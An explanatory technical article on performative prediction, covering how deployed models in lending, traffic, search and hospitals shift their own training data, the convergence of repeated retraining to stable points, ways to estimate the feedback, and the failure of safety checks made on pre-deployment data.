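# Repeated retraining when deployment changes the data: convergence, oscillation and safety limits at the fixed point

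## How a deployed model changes the data it is retrained on

Most predictive models in regular use are retrained repeatedly. An organisation fits a model to past data, deploys it, collects new data while it runs, and then fits a replacement. The deployed model often changes the new data. A credit score changes the loan a person gets, and a traffic forecast changes the road a driver takes, so the data used to train the next model contain the effects of the last one. Textbook machine learning leaves out these effects and treats the new data as a fresh sample from a world that the model does not change. Researchers call predictions that have such effects performative, and the field that studies them performative prediction.

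An operator trains a model and deploys it. People act on its predictions or adapt to them, and the operator records what they do and trains the next model on those records. Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that no learning system in real use can avoid this loop, though the strength and direction of the effect vary from case to case. The number of rounds can also be limited. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of a large platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Such an operator sees few rounds of retraining and would like to know beforehand what they will lead to.

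### Lending and traffic

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a high risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The payments strain the borrower and make default more likely than it was before the prediction. This feedback is self-reinforcing because the prediction moves the outcome towards the predicted one.

*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on 144,000 Mexican cardholders between 2007 and 2009. Cutting the annual interest rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points over 26 months, against a base rate of 19%. Regulators at the central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect on the newest borrowers, and losing a job affected default about seven times as much as the 30-point difference in interest. So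 interest rates feed back into default, but much more weakly than the regulators predicted, and the effect differs between groups of borrowers.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In the lending model of *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), receiving a loan can lower the chance of default because the borrower has cash in hand, or raise it because the borrower has more debt. Applicants may also respond to the scoring rule itself. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a bank could perhaps handle the effect of the interest rate on default by making its predictions conditional on the rate, but that applicants who change their payment patterns to look safer are a harder problem because they break the correlations the model relied on.

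Traffic forecasts, by contrast, create self-negating feedback. When a navigation service forecasts a quick trip along some road, drivers switch to it and the trip gets slower, which moves the outcome away from the prediction. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) provides good field evidence that routing advice moves traffic. In an experiment in ten US cities, Google Maps steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city on alternating days over six months. This changed the recommended route on under 2% of trips, and speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%. Because the rerouting was deliberate, we can infer little from it about how large the effect of an ordinary forecast is. Simulations in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) are closer to everyday use. As more drivers followed the services' advice, the recommended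 routes concentrated on fewer roads, in every city and for every service.

### Where the framework came from

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Suppose the outcome is a continuous function R of the published forecast, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The graph of R then runs unbroken from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. A correct public forecast can therefore exist, but the argument does not guarantee that a forecaster who keeps correcting past errors will reach it.

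*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2020, applied the idea to machine learning. It replaces the single forecast with a model that has many parameters, and the single outcome with a population of cases. It also makes retraining the main subject.

### The definitions

The distribution map D gives the distribution D(θ) of the data that arises after the operator deploys the model with parameters θ. A data point z usually consists of a case's features and its outcome, and deployment may change either. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts z.

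Full retraining replaces the current model θ(t) by the one with the lowest average loss on the data that θ(t) induced:

θ(t+1) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ(t)).

Here E is the average, "argmin" means the value of θ that gives the minimum, and "z ~ D" means that z follows the distribution D. This procedure is called repeated risk minimization. It is an idealisation because it assumes that the operator sees the distribution without sampling noise and finds the exact minimum.

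A stable point θ_S is a model that full retraining returns unchanged:

θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ_S).

The performative optimum θ_O is the model with the lowest loss on the data it induces itself:

θ_O = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ).

The formulas differ only in the last bracket. The definition of the stable point compares all candidate models on the same data, D(θ_S), while the definition of the optimum compares each candidate on the data it would itself produce. An operator can check for stability by refitting on current data and seeing whether the same model comes back. Even if it does, a better model may exist, and the operator cannot rule this out from current data, which do not show how the population would respond to models that have never run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where nothing one hears challenges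 what one already believes.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the gap between the stable point and the optimum. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so a more extreme prediction makes the coin more biased. Under squared loss, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, θ is 0.25 at the stable point, and when X = +1 the model predicts heads with probability 0.75, which matches the true probability. At the optimum, θ is about 0.33, and the model predicts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77. Its average loss is still lower, 0.183 against 0.1875, because the exaggerated prediction pushes the coin towards certainty, which makes it easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A low loss alone does not establish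 whether a bank or a recommender system should steer in this way.

### A worked example with one number

Much of the theory is visible in a model with a single parameter. Deploying θ produces outcomes with mean μ + aθ, where a is the feedback coefficient: the change in the mean outcome per unit change in the deployed prediction. Feedback is self-reinforcing when a is above 0 and self-negating when a is below 0. The loss is ½(z − θ)², and the number that minimises average squared loss is the mean, so full retraining comes down to

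θ(t+1) = μ + aθ(t).

Setting θ(t+1) equal to θ(t) gives the stable point μ/(1 − a), provided a is not 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses this set-up, with a normal distribution of fixed spread, as its test case. Hardt derives the same recursion for entire prediction functions, so it applies beyond this simple example.

Suppose a navigation service forecasts a delay of θ minutes on some road. If it forecasts no delay, the road fills up and the true mean delay is μ = 3 minutes. Each minute added to the forecast leads enough drivers to avoid the road that the true mean delay falls by half a minute, so a = −0.5. The service starts at θ = 0 and retrains after each round.

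| Round | Forecast deployed, θ | Mean delay that follows, 3 − 0.5θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.0625 |

Each forecast equals the mean delay from the previous round. The forecasts alternate above and below 3/1.5 = 2, and their distance from 2 halves each round: 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. At θ = 2, the service forecasts a two-minute delay and drivers wait two minutes on average. This is also the performative optimum because the forecast changes the mean delay but not the spread, so the service can't reduce its error by using the forecast to influence delays.

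Suppose the sign of a is positive instead, with a = 0.5 and μ = 3 again, and θ is a predicted default rate in per cent. Starting from θ = 0, the predictions are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, and they approach 6 without overshooting. At 6 the model is perfectly accurate, since it predicts that 6% of borrowers will default and 6% do. But half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction, and the bank can't tell this from its own records.

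A coefficient of 0.5 is probably much too high for real lending. In the trial that Castellanos and colleagues report, a 30-percentage-point difference in interest rates changed the default rate by 2.5 points, or about 0.08 points of default per point of interest. If a bank added two points of interest for each point of predicted default, the coefficient a would be about 0.17 and the stable prediction would be 3.6% instead of 3%. This conversion is crude and assumes a linear response, but it shows the rough scale.

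### Sensitivity, curvature and smoothness

With many parameters there is no single coefficient a, and the theory needs a general measure of how far deployment moves the data. The usual one is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture two distributions as two heaps of sand of equal weight. The distance between them is the least average distance over which one must carry the sand to turn the first heap into the second. If every trip on a road takes one minute longer than before, the distribution of trip times has moved by one minute. Sensitivity, ε, is the most the data distribution can move, by this measure, per unit change in the model's parameters:

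W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Two properties of the loss matter as well. Strong convexity says how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A loss with strong convexity γ rises at least as fast as a parabola of curvature γ, which pins the minimum in place:

ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The symbol ∇ℓ is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. Smoothness, β, limits how much that slope can change when the data point changes:

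‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Deploying a model one unit away from the old one moves the data by at most ε. That changes the average slope of the loss by at most εβ, which, with curvature γ, shifts the minimum by at most εβ/γ. This number is the feedback ratio ρ, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that full retraining converges to a unique stable point whenever ρ is below 1. In the traffic example, the slope of the loss is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1. A one-minute change in the forecast shifts the whole distribution of delays by half a minute, so ε = 0.5. Hence ρ is also 0.5, the factor by which the error shrinks in the table. Because ε has no sign, it is the same for a = 0.5 and a = −0.5, and an operator who knows only ε cannot tell whether the model will approach the stable point from one side or oscillate around it.

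The assumption that ε is finite can also fail. If physicians treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off, a tiny change in the model can change whether a patient is treated, which makes the chance of the outcome jump. Farina and Perdomo call the requirement of weak and smoothly varying influence "patently false in practice" for this sort of reason. The assumption can still hold when decisions depend on a threshold. In the lending model of *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, the bank moves an approval threshold, and only applicants who score between the old and new thresholds get a different decision. As long as scores do not bunch at one value, a small move of the threshold changes the data only a little.

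### Slow responses and outside drift

The distribution D(θ) is assumed to depend only on the deployed model θ, so deploying the same model in March and again in November would produce the same data. This is roughly right for some systems. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of new route advice, whereas loan applicants may need years to work out how to respond to a new scoring rule. A population that responds slowly is stateful, meaning that its data depend on its previous state as well as on the current model. Describing it requires replacing D(θ) with a transition map, Tr(θ, Q), which takes the model and the present distribution Q and gives the next distribution. The pace of retraining matters for such a population because a bank that retrains every quarter fits each model to people who are still partway through responding to an earlier one.

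The data also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the two causes with a hospital example. An ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of the software the hospital uses. But a prediction that a patient is likely to be readmitted may lead to preventive care that keeps the patient at home. Both shift the hospital's data, but only the second depends on which model the hospital deploys.

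Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two in one formula. Writing w(t) for the share of the data that comes from outside causes and P(t) for the distribution of that share, the data in round t follow

(1 − w(t))D(θ) + w(t)P(t).

Feedback is weaker when some of the data comes from a source the model cannot influence. If a fifth of the delay records in the traffic example come from such a source, the coefficient changes from −0.5 to −0.4. But outside changes also move the stable point. If roadworks raise μ from 3 to 3.6 minutes, the stable forecast rises from 2 to 2.4 minutes. If conditions keep changing, the stable point keeps moving, and retraining follows it more or less closely without ever settling.

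### The question about safety

Operators often have to keep some harm below a set level: a delay, an error rate, a disparity between groups. Let h(z; θ) be the harm and c the limit. Before releasing θ(t+1), the operator can check whether

E[h(z; θ(t+1))] ≤ c, where z ~ D(θ(t)),

because the data in hand come from the old model. What people will experience is the same average with z ~ D(θ(t+1)). The check uses one distribution, and the limit has to hold on another.

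The traffic example shows how a model can pass a safety check and then break the limit after retraining. Suppose the city wants the mean delay on the road to stay at or below 1.8 minutes so that ambulances can get through. In round 1, the forecast of three minutes keeps drivers away, the delay is 1.5 minutes, and the check passes. The service then retrains on those data and forecasts 1.5 minutes, so the drivers come back and the delay rises to 2.25 minutes. Further retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the loop converges to a delay of 2 minutes, which is also over the limit.

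*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) sensibly recommends thorough testing before deployment and close examination during it, although the forecast of 1.5 would have passed a test on old data alone. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) takes a more direct approach and builds the population's response into the check. For loan approvals, it adjusts the decision threshold in a series of steps, and it kept the risk under control even while applicants tried to game the score. However, the procedure may sometimes return only its default safe threshold.

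## Measuring how strongly deployment moves the data

The traffic example assumed a = −0.5. The operator of a real system has to estimate a, which requires comparing two models or two treatments.

Even then, the comparison gives only a lower bound on sensitivity. Since ε is a maximum over all pairs of models, any two deployed models θ and θ′ tell us only that

ε ≥ W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) / ‖θ − θ′‖.

Forecasts of 0 and 3 minutes led to mean delays of 3 and 1.5 minutes, so ε is at least 1.5/3 = 0.5. An untested pair of models might give a higher ratio. Measurements can therefore show that feedback is too strong for the convergence theorem, but showing that it is weak enough also requires an assumption, such as a linear response.

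### Deploying models at random

The most reliable method is to run two models over the same weeks and randomly assign cases to them. Other changes during those weeks affect both groups alike, so any difference in mean outcomes is due to the models, apart from chance. Dividing that difference by the difference in predictions gives *a*.

This works only if the model used for one case does not affect the outcome of another. Traffic does not meet this condition, because a driver who sees the old forecast still sits in the jam caused by drivers who see the new one. The Google Maps experiment therefore alternated the two forecasts by day instead of splitting up the drivers on a given day.

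An outsider can run such an experiment too. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured, without help from the search engines, how much the order of search results affects clicks. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results page for each query before the user saw it. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, nearly all on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the click rate of the original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, the combination of ads, the box and a one-place demotion reduced them by 66%. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample is not representative, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect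 of a two-place drop in the UK.

The changes had to be small because users who notice that results have got worse may search differently afterwards, and then one query affects the next. The Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week for this reason.

The experiment estimates a platform's performative power, which *Performative Power* (2022) defined as the largest average change in people's outcomes that the platform could cause by switching from its current conduct to an alternative. Like ε, performative power is a maximum, so each arrangement tested gives a lower bound. However, it is not a feedback coefficient, because a swap of two results is not measured in units of prediction. Only the search engine's operator knows how far the predicted click rate would have to move to produce the swap. If it had to move 10 percentage points, the 19-point drop would imply a coefficient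 of 1.9, and if it had to move 40 points, the coefficient would be just under 0.5.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so if an engine had ranked results by clicks, retraining on its own data would have confirmed nearly all of these orderings. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the rankings as close to performatively stable. Relevance still affected clicks, since the original first result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

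### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Many operators will not randomise, but they do treat people differently on either side of a score cut-off. People just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same score, so a jump in outcomes there estimates the effect of the treatment. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Wisconsin's education department predicted each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk around a cut-off of 0.785. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared students on either side of the category boundaries. Labeling a student high rather than moderate risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and labeling a student moderate rather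 than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The state hoped its warnings would help more students graduate on time, and both estimates are in that direction, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Schools may not have known what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave them no prescriptive guidance and collected no systematic data on what they did.

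The evidence from a hospital is somewhat stronger. At Stanford, a commercial model recalculated each patient's risk of deterioration every 15 minutes, and a score of 65 triggered an alert for the nurse and physician to confer and complete a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,938 patients, 963 of whom had a highest score within 7 points of the cut-off. The alert reduced escalations of care (emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac or respiratory arrests) by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The same comparison showed no significant jump in data from before the alerts or from units without them, which supports attributing the reduction to the alerts. But the interval includes zero when the analysis extends to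 patients more than 9 points from the cut-off, and the researchers found no significant effect on deaths.

Suppose the hospital now retrains on these records. Patients who scored just above 65 did better than their condition would suggest because staff intervened. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how this makes a model appear to have overestimated the risk. A naive refit would lower those patients' scores, so some would no longer trigger an alert and their escalations could return. The feedback can also have the opposite sign. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a prediction of death that leads clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment.

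### Why the response jumps

When decisions are made at a cut-off, ε may not be finite. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an extreme case in which the model is a single number, θ. The outcome is 1 if θ is at most 0.5 and 0 if θ is larger. Models at 0.5 and 0.501 produce outcomes one unit apart, so ε must be at least 1/0.001 = 1,000. Models at 0.5 and 0.50001 require an ε of at least 100,000. No finite ε works for every pair of models, and full retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

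Stanford is a better example of such a jump than the Wisconsin schools, which Farina and Perdomo cite as empirical evidence. They overstate the Wisconsin result, whose confidence interval includes zero.

As in the lending model with a moving approval threshold, sensitivity can still be finite if scores do not bunch at the cut-off. Stanford's figures allow a rough estimate of its size. The 963 patients near the cut-off were spread over 14 points of score, or about 0.7% of all patients per point. Moving the cut-off by one point would therefore change the alert for about 0.7% of patients. If each change shifts a patient's chance of escalation by 10.4 percentage points, the hospital's overall escalation rate would move by about 0.07 percentage points, which suggests a small and finite sensitivity. Bunching is more likely with a coarse points system, and it is total when everyone receives the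 same forecast. An operator can check for it by plotting the number of cases at each score near the cut-off.

### Reading the feedback from successive models

An operator who retrains regularly may already have the data for an estimate. Hardt proves that three consecutive models are enough if the mean outcome responds linearly to the prediction and nothing else changes. In the one-number example, two rounds of full retraining give

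θ(t+1) = μ + aθ(t)

θ(t+2) = μ + aθ(t+1).

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the unknown μ:

θ(t+2) − θ(t+1) = a[θ(t+1) − θ(t)].

So a is the ratio of the second change to the first. The first line then gives μ = θ(t+1) − aθ(t), and the stable point is μ/(1 − a).

The navigation service's first three forecasts were 0, 3 and 1.5 minutes. The changes between them are 3 and −1.5, so a = −1.5/3 = −0.5. Then μ = 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, and the stable point is 3/1.5 = 2. The service could deploy a two-minute forecast next and skip the remaining oscillation. The method also works when retraining would never settle. Forecasts of 0.9, 1.2, 0.6 and 1.8 swing more and more widely, but the first three are enough to give a = −2 and a stable point of 1.

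For a model that makes a different prediction f for each case, Hardt compares the changes across a fixed reference population:

a = ⟨f(t+2) − f(t+1), f(t+1) − f(t)⟩ / ‖f(t+1) − f(t)‖².

The top is the average product of the two changes and the bottom is the average square of the first, so a is the slope of a regression of the second change on the first. (If the training penalises large predictions, the operator must scale the slope up to allow for the penalty.)

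A single slope can mislead when groups respond differently, as borrowers did in the Mexican credit card trial. Suppose successive predictions are 0, 3 and 4.5 for established borrowers and 0, 3 and 3 for an equal number of new borrowers. The slopes are 0.5 and 0, and the stable points are 6 and 3. Pooling the groups gives a slope of 0.25 and a stable point of 4, which is wrong for both. Hardt addresses this by estimating the slope separately for each kind of case.

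Sampling noise also limits the method. If each round's mean delay comes from 400 trips with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, its standard error is 0.1 minutes. The standard error of the ratio is about √2 × 0.1 divided by the size of the first change, or 0.05 when that change is 3 minutes. Three rounds later, the forecast moves by only 0.375 minutes and the error is 0.38, almost as large as the coefficient itself. The early, large changes provide nearly all the information, and an operator who deletes the old models loses it. For a full model, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, derive confidence intervals for each retrained version and show that its uncertainty includes error from every earlier round.

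Outside drift does more damage, because collecting more data does not cure it. If μ changes between rounds, the subtraction no longer removes it:

θ(t+2) − θ(t+1) = a[θ(t+1) − θ(t)] + [μ(t+1) − μ(t)].

If roadworks raise μ from 3 to 3.6 after the first round, the forecasts become 0, 3 and 2.1, and the ratio is −0.3 instead of −0.5. If μ rises to 6, the forecasts are 0, 3 and 4.5, the same sequence as in the self-reinforcing default example. The operator would then get the sign of the feedback wrong and would estimate the stable point as 6 when it is really 4.

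A fourth model offers a partial check, since two successive ratios should agree if nothing has drifted. Randomisation is better and needs no additional model. Suppose the service keeps showing the old forecast of zero on a random half of the days after the roadworks begin. The mean delay is 3.6 minutes on those days and 2.1 minutes on days with the new forecast of three. Dividing the difference of −1.5 by the forecast change of 3 gives −0.5 again.

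The ratio also fails when the outcome jumps as the deployed model changes. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, the models 0, 1, 0 give a = −1 and a calculated stable point of 0.5. But deploying 0.5 produces an outcome of 1, and no stable point exists. Before trusting a calculated stable point, an operator should deploy it and check whether refitting returns the same model.

### Deployed systems over several retrainings

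Nobody appears to have published a study that follows a deployed system through successive retrainings to a fixed point, in medicine or elsewhere. Each field measurement above covers only one step of the loop, from a prediction or ranking to what people did next.

Wisconsin comes closest to having the necessary history. Perdomo and colleagues report that the department trained new models every year on the five latest cohorts with known graduation outcomes. Because eighth-graders take years to reach graduation, the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The first available scores date from 2013–14, so the system could have influenced at most three of those five cohorts. The state stopped using it in 2023, before the feedback loop between predictions and training data had repeated many times.

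In Scotland, a national score predicts each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 3 ran every month from 2013 to 2023 without a model update. Version 4 was fitted to the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when family doctors could already see the version 3 scores and act on them. It may therefore rate patients as low-risk when their doctors had successfully kept them out of hospital. This is a real case of deployment changing the training data, but it includes only one update in a decade, which also introduced a new modelling method, and the plan is to run version 4 without regular retraining too. The ratio can't be calculated from this case because it requires two changes between models, and two versions give only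 one.

### When outcomes are missing for rejected cases

The discussion so far assumes that the operator sees everyone's outcome, but a bank sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts, and a hospital confirms a diagnosis only in the patients it tests. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels, and they can make it look as if there is feedback when there is none.

Suppose half of all applicants have a 2% risk of default and half have a 10% risk, whatever the bank does. The bank's first model predicts an average of 3%, so the bank lends to everyone and records 6%. The retrained model predicts 6%, so the bank lends only to the safer half and records 2%. The three successive models therefore predict 3%, 6% and 2%, and the second change is −4/3 times the first. This looks like strong self-negating feedback, even though no applicant's risk has changed.

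Selective labels also change where retraining ends up. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example in which the model again has no effect on anyone's behaviour. Every applicant would repay. A tenth of them have a feature x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ must lie between 0 and some cap, say 3. The bank accepts anyone for whom θx is at least 0. If it saw everyone's outcomes, the best θ would be 0. But a bank that starts from any θ above 0 accepts only the x = 1 group, sees all of them repay, and retrains to θ = 3. The model then gives the other 90% of applicants a 5% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay.

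Refitting on the next batch of accepted applicants gives θ = 3 again, so the model passes the usual check for a stable point. Its average log loss is 0.05 on accepted applicants but 2.75 on all applicants, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0. The bank could not detect this higher loss from its repayment records.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the features of rejected applicants, which the bank does have. The bank sets a lower and an upper bound on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and retrains on the actual loss for accepted applicants plus a worst-case loss for the others. For logistic regression, they prove that one such update lands within

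(R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

of the update the bank would have made with complete data. Here R is the largest size of the feature vector, O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, and l and u are the bounds. If the bank rejects 90% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the distance is at most 0.9R/γ. If it can narrow each chance to a range of 0.2, the limit falls to 0.18R/γ. In the researchers' lending simulations the method came close to retraining with every label, although they do not guarantee that it settles at a single model.

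A bank that has never lent to a certain kind of applicant may have little to base the bounds on. It could instead approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and weight their records to stand for the rest. This would supply the missing data, but some of the loans would go bad.

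## Checking whether full retraining will converge

Given values for ε, β and γ, an operator only has to check that the feedback ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, which guarantees convergence from any starting model. The proof by Perdomo and colleagues is short and shows what each assumption is for.

### The theorem and its proof

Let G(θ) be the model that full retraining returns when θ is the deployed model. Suppose the loss has strong convexity γ and smoothness β, and the distribution map has sensitivity ε. Then any two models θ and θ′ satisfy

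‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

Suppose two banks have identical customers, but one deploys θ and the other deploys θ′. Let f(φ) and f′(φ) be the average loss of a candidate model φ on the first and second bank's data, respectively. The banks refit and get u = G(θ) and v = G(θ′), so u minimises f and v minimises f′. The proof bounds the distance between u and v.

Applying strong convexity to f, once from v and once from the minimum u, gives

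f(u) ≥ f(v) + ∇f(v)·(u − v) + (γ/2)‖u − v‖²

f(v) ≥ f(u) + (γ/2)‖u − v‖².

Adding the two lines cancels the values of f and leaves

γ‖u − v‖² ≤ −∇f(v)·(u − v).

The optimality condition comes next. Since v minimises f′, moving from v towards u cannot lower f′ at first, so ∇f′(v)·(u − v) is at least 0. Adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true:

γ‖u − v‖² ≤ [∇f′(v) − ∇f(v)]·(u − v).

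Both gradients are taken at the same model, v, so they differ only because the two banks have different data. Moving one data point by a distance d changes its gradient by at most βd, and the gradient's inner product with u − v by at most βd‖u − v‖. By the definition of sensitivity, turning one bank's data into the other's requires moving points by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average. The right-hand side is therefore at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖‖u − v‖, and dividing both sides by γ‖u − v‖ gives the result.

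Banach's fixed-point theorem does the rest. When ρ is below 1, each change of model is at most ρ times the previous change, so all the changes together add up to a finite distance and the models converge. The limit is a stable point. There can't be two stable points, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. Comparing θ(t) with the stable point then gives

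‖θ(t) − θ_S‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ(0) − θ_S‖.

### How many rounds it takes

Retraining ln(k)/ln(1/ρ) times, rounded up, is enough to shrink the error by a factor of k. The first row of the table uses 0.17, the crude estimate for lending from the Mexican credit card trial.

| ρ | Rounds to cut the error tenfold | Rounds to cut it a thousandfold | The same, retraining quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 2 | 4 | 1 year |
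| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 0.9 | 22 | 66 | 16.5 years |
| 0.99 | 230 | 688 | 172 years |

A bank that retrains quarterly with ρ = 0.9 passes the test, but the guarantee is of little use to it because the economy and the bank's customers will change a good deal in 16 years, and those changes will move the stable point. A tenfold reduction in the distance to the stable point may be all the bank needs, but even that could take five and a half years.

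The operator doesn't know the stable point and so can't measure the error directly. It can bound the error using the latest change of model, because the changes still to come are at most ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on times that one:

‖θ(t) − θ_S‖ ≤ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × ‖θ(t) − θ(t−1)‖.

At ρ = 0.5, the remaining error is no larger than the last change. At ρ = 0.9, it can be nine times as large, so a small change between two versions is weak evidence that retraining has nearly converged.

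### What goes wrong without each assumption

A stable point can exist under weaker conditions than the theorem's, though retraining may never reach it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the parameters have a bounded range that includes its endpoints, the loss is continuous and convex, and ε is finite.

Strong convexity is necessary to guarantee convergence, even when feedback is tiny. Take the loss βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, and let every outcome y equal εθ, where β and ε are positive. The loss is linear in θ, so a refit with nonzero outcomes gives one end of the range. If the deployed θ is positive, so are the outcomes, and the refit gives −1. The outcomes then turn negative, and the next refit gives 1. The models alternate forever, however small ε is, although 0 is a stable point.

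The same problem arises in pricing. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) discusses a seller whose loss is minus the price times demand, where demand falls linearly as the price rises. A finite price maximises the seller's actual revenue, but refitting treats past demand as fixed, so a higher price always looks better and the chosen price is infinite.

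Full retraining can fail to converge even when the price is limited, as *Performative Prediction made practical* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) found in a simulation where the price could move at most 5 units from a baseline. Suppose mean demand is 2 − θ, where θ is the deviation from the baseline. At θ = −5, demand is 7, so the refit raises θ to the upper limit of 5. Demand there is −3 (the formula allows this), so the next refit returns θ to −5. Small gradient steps did converge in the study. In this example they would settle at θ = 2, where mean demand is zero and the seller earns nothing.

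Smoothness matters because a corner in the loss lets a small change in the data cause a large change in the slope. Perdomo and colleagues use a loss with such a corner:

C × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)².

Again let y = εθ, with ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 40. Deploying θ = 2 gives outcomes of 0.2. The first term is then at its minimum for any θ of −5 or lower, and C is large enough to bring the refit into that range. The second term is smaller for θ closer to 1, so the refit gives exactly −5. Deploying −5 gives outcomes of −0.5. The first term is then at its minimum for any θ of 2 or higher, and the refit returns to 2. For any ε above 0, a large enough C produces this kind of oscillation.

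Finally, ε has to be below γ/β. In the one-number example, β and γ are both 1. If a = 1 and μ = 1, each refit adds 1 to the model and no stable point exists. If a is greater than 1, a stable point exists again, but retraining moves the model away from it.

### Why a failed test does not prove divergence

ρ combines three worst cases, with ε set by the most responsive pair of models, β by the most sensitive data point, and γ by the flattest part of the loss. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that nobody can improve the rate without further assumptions, because for some problems the error shrinks no faster than ρᵗ. The navigation service is one such problem, since its ρ is 0.5 and its error halves each round. But other problems converge faster than ρᵗ, and some converge even when ρ is well above 1.

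The test can fail even when retraining converges. One reason is that ε includes movements in the data that don't affect the loss. Suppose each extra minute of forecast delay also makes drivers leave three minutes earlier, and the service records departure times. A data point now moves by √(0.5² + 3²), or about 3.04 minutes, for each minute of forecast delay, so ε and ρ rise to 3.04 and the test fails. But the loss doesn't depend on departure times, so retraining produces the same forecasts as before. An operator should leave out of ε any data that the loss doesn't use.

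An exact condition is available when retraining is affine, meaning that the new model is a constant plus a matrix times the old one:

θ(t+1) = μ + Aθ(t).

This happens, for example, when a model predicts several quantities under squared loss and their means respond linearly to the predictions. Subtracting the stable point from both sides shows that the error e(t) = θ(t) − θ_S follows e(t+1) = Ae(t), so that

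e(t) = Aᵗe(0).

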